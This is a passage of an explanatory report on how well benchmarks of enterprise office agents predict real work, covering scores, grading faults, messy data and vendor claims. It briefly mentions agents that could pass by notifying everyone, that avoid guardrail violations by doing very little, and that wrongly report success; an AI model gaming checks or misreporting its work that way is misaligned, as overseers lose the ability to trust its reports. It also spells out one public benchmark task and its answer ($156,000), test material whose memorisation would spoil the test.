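In one public example, the agent has to record a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Two other customers have almost the same name. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, and only the newer one, 1.30, is valid, so the agent has to report the €120,000 sale as $156,000. It must also find an email with the rules on whom to notify, and discover that a related account has an urgent support problem, so it has to notify one more team.

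The grader checks that the right teams received the news and that three other teams did not, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes an independent test on 657 of the private tasks. Its score is the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking a guardrail, a condition that holds at the start and must still hold at the end. Claude Fable 5 led in July with 48.6%. By the end of November, Gemini 4 Neon had reached 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives but lost credit for broken guardrails.

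An agent that does very little can easily avoid violations. Two small versions of Gemma 3, an older open model, were among the models that broke the fewest guardrails, with an average of 0.00 violations per task.

Zapier also has a stricter score, which counts a task only if the agent passes every check in it. In early December, the best scores ranged from 43.3% in HR, by GPT-6.2 Astra, to 68.0% in marketing and operations, both by Gemini 4 Neon. The top scores in the six areas average 58%, so no single model can have completed much more than 58% of the tasks overall.

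Memorized answers probably don't explain the rise since July, because developers can't see the private tasks. But developers can train models on the 600 public tasks, which involve similar work in the same programs, so the scores may still overestimate how well an agent would do with software it has never used.

### Do high scores predict useful work?

No independent study seems to compare agents' benchmark scores with their results in a real company. The available evidence comes mostly from companies that sell or use agents. Fortune (2026) reports that ServiceNow's own agent resolves IT service cases 99% faster than people do. Docusign aims to have agents resolve 90% of its IT tickets. The city of Raleigh reports a 98% "deflection rate" on employee requests.

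None of these figures measures how often the agents were right. A fast answer can be wrong, and Docusign's 90% is a target. A request counts as deflected if it doesn't reach the staff, which may be because the agent solved the problem or because the employee gave up.

Results from other benchmarks suggest that a high score may not carry over to another company. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74.9% of the retail tasks but only 14.7% of those at the auto insurer, and GPT-5.2 completed 70.2% and 22.4%. Something in the setup may have held Claude Opus 4.6 back, since the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 58.2% of the insurer's tasks. Even so, an insurer that picked an agent by its retail score could have chosen badly.

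Benchmarks may understate how well agents would do at work, because a benchmark agent usually starts each task without the training a new employee gets or colleagues to ask for help. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16.7% of the customer service tasks on its own and 55.7% with a plan written by an expert. In HR, plans raised its score from 21.6% to 56.5%. A company could write such plans for its most common tasks.

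This comparison probably exaggerates what ordinary training would achieve. The experts wrote a separate plan for each task, explaining which rules applied and in what order to act, so the agent received part of the solution. Even with these plans, the agent failed more than 40% of the tasks.

Faulty grading also lowers scores, as it did in some of the runs that Dong and colleagues audited, and SaaS-Bench may have similar faults. Claude Opus 4.6 failed two checks in the run with the misdated bill, but Shi and colleagues attribute only one failure to a mistake by the agent. If the other was due to a fault in the test, the agent would have failed the task even with the right date.

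All-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit for useful partial work. If an agent completes four of five steps and reports which one is missing, a person can finish the job. Partial work is less useful when the agent wrongly reports success, because someone then has to check all five steps.

Benchmarks may overstate how well agents would do at work, because their data is usually cleaner than a company's. Salesforce points out that real customer records often have missing fields and duplicates in different departments. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated company with problems of this kind, including conflicting timestamps and searches that leave out results without warning. An agent that trusts the first record it finds could do well in τ-bench but badly in that simulated company.

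Mistakes in a benchmark also have no lasting consequences, because the software restores the original data before the next run. In a company, a wrong refund stays in the accounts, where other people and agents may rely on it.

Much office work also isn't finished when the agent delivers its result. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) distinguishes tasks that end at delivery from responsibilities that stay open until someone approves the result or a later event requires a change. A τ-bench run ends with the conversation, so it doesn't test whether an agent would find out a week later that a refund hadn't arrived.

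The tests are most likely to understate how well agents handle short, frequent requests when a company has clear instructions and someone checks the results. They are more likely to overstate how well agents handle long work with messy records, especially if nobody reviews the agent's changes. A company can get better evidence by running an agent on copies of its own past cases, including ones that went wrong, and having experienced staff check both the final records and the agent's account of what it did.
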